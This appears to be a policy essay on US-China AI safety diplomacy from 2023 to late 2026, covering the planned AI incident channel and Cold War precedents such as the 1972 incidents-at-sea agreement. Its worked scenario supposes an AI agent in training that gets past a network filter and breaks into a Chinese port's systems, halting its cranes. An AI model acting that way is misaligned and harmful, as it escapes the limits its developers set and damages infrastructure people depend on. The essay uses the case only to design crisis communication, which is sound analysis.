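Even the shared concerns involve secrets. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. But a test of whether a model can break into a power station contains much of what an attacker would want to know. The governments could more safely compare how they run tests, such as how many attempts a model gets, and keep the most dangerous test questions secret.

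The United States and China are much less likely to agree on limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If he is right, the talks could become harder as China catches up, even though the United States would then have the most reason to want them.

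### From Woodside to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi started the process at Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. They agreed that officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed to restart military talks that China had cut off the year before.

Diplomats and security officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint text. They did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

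The presidents achieved a little more in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts, but the presidents did not arrange any way to check compliance. The promise was probably easy to make, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one and no nuclear power had shown any wish to give a machine that decision.

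Under Trump, the officials who run the trade talks took over discussions of AI from diplomats. In September 2026, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired a session in the United States on AI. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

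The new arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks because Bessent and He are close to their presidents and can trade a concession on AI for one on minerals or tariffs. But a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks as well. Under the two countries' trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, the United States was to hold off new technology curbs while China kept exporting critical minerals. Each government already thinks the other has fallen short.

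### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main result on AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not run major military operations by itself. Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear promise, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included it.

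The two governments' accounts of the September and November meetings differ in several places.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; both leaders accepted the term | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel, September | The leaders agreed to set one up | The same |
| Military AI, November | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military limits |
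| Shared rules, November | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

The name matters little if the same officials attend. The difference on military AI is more serious, because China could later deny having accepted any limit on its armed forces without contradicting its published account. Bessent's version also doesn't specify how much a human has to do. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, software might still choose hundreds of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

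Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on 20 November. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that this was a new position for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win. He may have been serious, since he had just replaced his cyber director over technology outages at home. But he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

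The governments also planned another session of the dialogue for November, and United Daily News reported that both had confirmed the 27th. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the session was still due that month. He proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. As of early December, it is unclear whether the session took place.

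The incident channel was not operating in mid-November. Sources told Reuters that the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA. Nothing reported from Shenzhen suggests that the channel has since started.

### Taking one incident through the channel

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is training gets past a network filter and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port, stopping its cranes. The port's engineers trace the traffic to a data centre in Virginia. The two countries are in the middle of a dispute over chips, and Chinese officials have to decide whether this is an accident or an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would currently reassure the other.

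They first need to define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. If it covered every intrusion that involved AI, the duty officers would spend their time on ordinary hacking. If it covered only proven accidents, American officials could stay silent about the port until they had finished investigating. Washington and Moscow dealt with this in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents by including unauthorised and unexplained incidents as well as accidental ones. An AI version could cover any AI system that appears to be acting without permission inside the other country's critical infrastructure, whatever the suspected cause.

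Someone has to be available day or night to answer an urgent message about AI. Bessent and He may be asleep when it arrives, and neither can switch off an AI agent himself. The United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988, with staff on duty around the clock to exchange messages in agreed formats. Similar centres for AI would each also need an emergency contact at every leading developer in their own country and the authority to contact a minister at any hour.

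Time limits have to be much shorter than those in the New York and California laws, because Chinese officials with a paralysed port will not wait for days. The rule could require a first reply within an hour, even if the Americans can say only that they are investigating, followed by a fuller message after six hours and a written account within a week. In this case, the Chinese would probably send the first message, because the port noticed the break-in before the company did.

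The American reply has to be useful without revealing too much. It could list the internet addresses the agent is using, so that the port can block them, and say when the company shut the agent down. The company would not have to hand over the model or its training methods. The decision is harder if the agent used a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Describing the flaw would help the port repair its systems but would also give Chinese intelligence a way into other systems. The two governments could agree in advance to ask the software's maker for a fix first and share the technical details afterwards.

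#### What a message is worth

A notice might also be a lie. Suppose Chinese officials at first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%, so that out of 1,000 such cases, 300 would be attacks and 700 would be accidents. They believe Washington would send a prompt notice after 90% of the accidents and a false one to cover up 30% of the attacks.

- A notice would follow 90 of the attacks and 630 of the accidents, so receiving one cuts the chance of an attack to 90/720, or 12.5%.
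- Silence would follow 210 of the attacks and 70 of the accidents, so hearing nothing raises the chance to 210/280, or 75%.

The notice would be worthless if Washington were as likely to claim an accident after an attack as after a real accident. It would be more convincing if it included information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the addresses the agent is using.

The second result is a reason to agree on rules for crises. With no channel, the Chinese estimate would have stayed at 30%, but when a working channel exists, silence looks like a sign of guilt. It is therefore dangerous for one side to stop answering without warning, as has happened with other channels. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The governments could promise to keep the AI channel open when they suspend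 other contacts, to use it only for incidents, and to send test messages every day so that both know it works.

### How earlier rivals managed

#### From Geneva to the missile treaty

In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva for the first American-Soviet summit in six years. They settled none of their main disputes over weapons, but they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that statement in Shenzhen 41 years later. Reagan and Gorbachev also asked experts to study the idea of risk reduction centres, which opened in 1988.

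At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev went much further than their advisers had expected. Over two days they discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons and even eliminating them. The talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, because Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

But each side now knew what the other might accept, and their negotiators kept meeting in Geneva, as they had since early 1985. In February 1987, Gorbachev agreed to deal with medium-range missiles separately from space defences. That December, fourteen months after Reykjavik, he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from each side checking the other's work. The treaty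 lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

The leaders made the difference here, since officials had failed for years to settle the question of medium-range missiles. But the case supports a deal on frontier AI less than it first appears to. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them, and the two countries could give up one type while keeping thousands of other nuclear weapons. A government that gave up its most capable AI models might have nothing comparable left.

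Gorbachev's decision to separate the two subjects is easier to copy. China could accept an incident channel and the United States could share warnings while American export controls on chips stay in place.

#### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some ships collided. In May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow, the two navies' leaders signed an agreement on incidents at sea. The two sides promised to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They also agreed to report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

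At the reviews, naval officers could discuss specific encounters privately. They met almost every year, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a South Korean airliner in 1983. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in a 1985 article in International Security. Confrontations still occurred. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

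This is the closest model for an AI incident channel. Both navies wanted to avoid accidental collisions, neither had to give up any ships, and specialists did most of the work. But a navy can give its captains orders, whereas private companies run most frontier AI agents. Naval officers could also usually see whose ship had come too close, while investigators of the port break-in might need days to find out whose agent it was and whether anyone had sent it.

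#### The US-China maritime talks

The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in 1998, but it only set up consultations. They did not agree on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air until 2014. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime meetings and other military talks to show its displeasure at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Officers did not meet under the agreement again until April 2024, five months after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart military contacts.

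The talks did better in 2026, when China went ahead with them even though the United States had announced its new limits on computing power two days before they opened. Chinese and American officers held their annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They reviewed how both sides had followed the rules during the year and set the agenda for a working group in 2027.

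### Whether rivalry makes leaders more useful or less

The maritime talks fit two opposite views of what rivalry does to leaders' meetings. According to the first, only leaders have enough authority to make rivals cooperate. Officials could not restart the military talks until Biden and Xi told them to. The current dispute over chips also supports this view. Bessent's and Rubio's departments helped draft the November curbs, and both men then sat beside Trump as he called Xi a friend. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that "Trump is Xi's best option" because divisions within the administration were driving the curbs. Chinese officials therefore have little reason to ask anyone below the president whether American policy will hold.

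The second view is that a channel dependent on leaders will close when relations are worst. Pelosi's visit stopped the maritime talks for well over a year, though it had nothing to do with safety at sea. If a channel is closed only one month in ten, but dangerous misunderstandings are four times as common in those months, then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, of those misunderstandings will happen while the channel is closed.

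The events of November 2026 count somewhat against this second view. Although the United States imposed serious new restrictions, the presidents still met, the officers talked in Shanghai, and China kept exporting its minerals. But China was mainly waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules. A researcher at its commerce ministry said China was showing patience and might still act. A dispute over chips is also a milder test than a crisis over Taiwan would be.

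Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and a channel that depends on their friendship might not outlast his term. The record suggests that leaders have to start a channel, but that it is more likely to survive if specialists then run it with little publicity, as the US and Soviet navies did from 1972. Both leaders have approved the AI channel, but specialists are apparently not running it yet.

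Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. They can make progress on the channel without settling the dispute over chips. They could name the two offices that will run it and tell them in writing to keep answering even if the trade truce lapses on 10 January.
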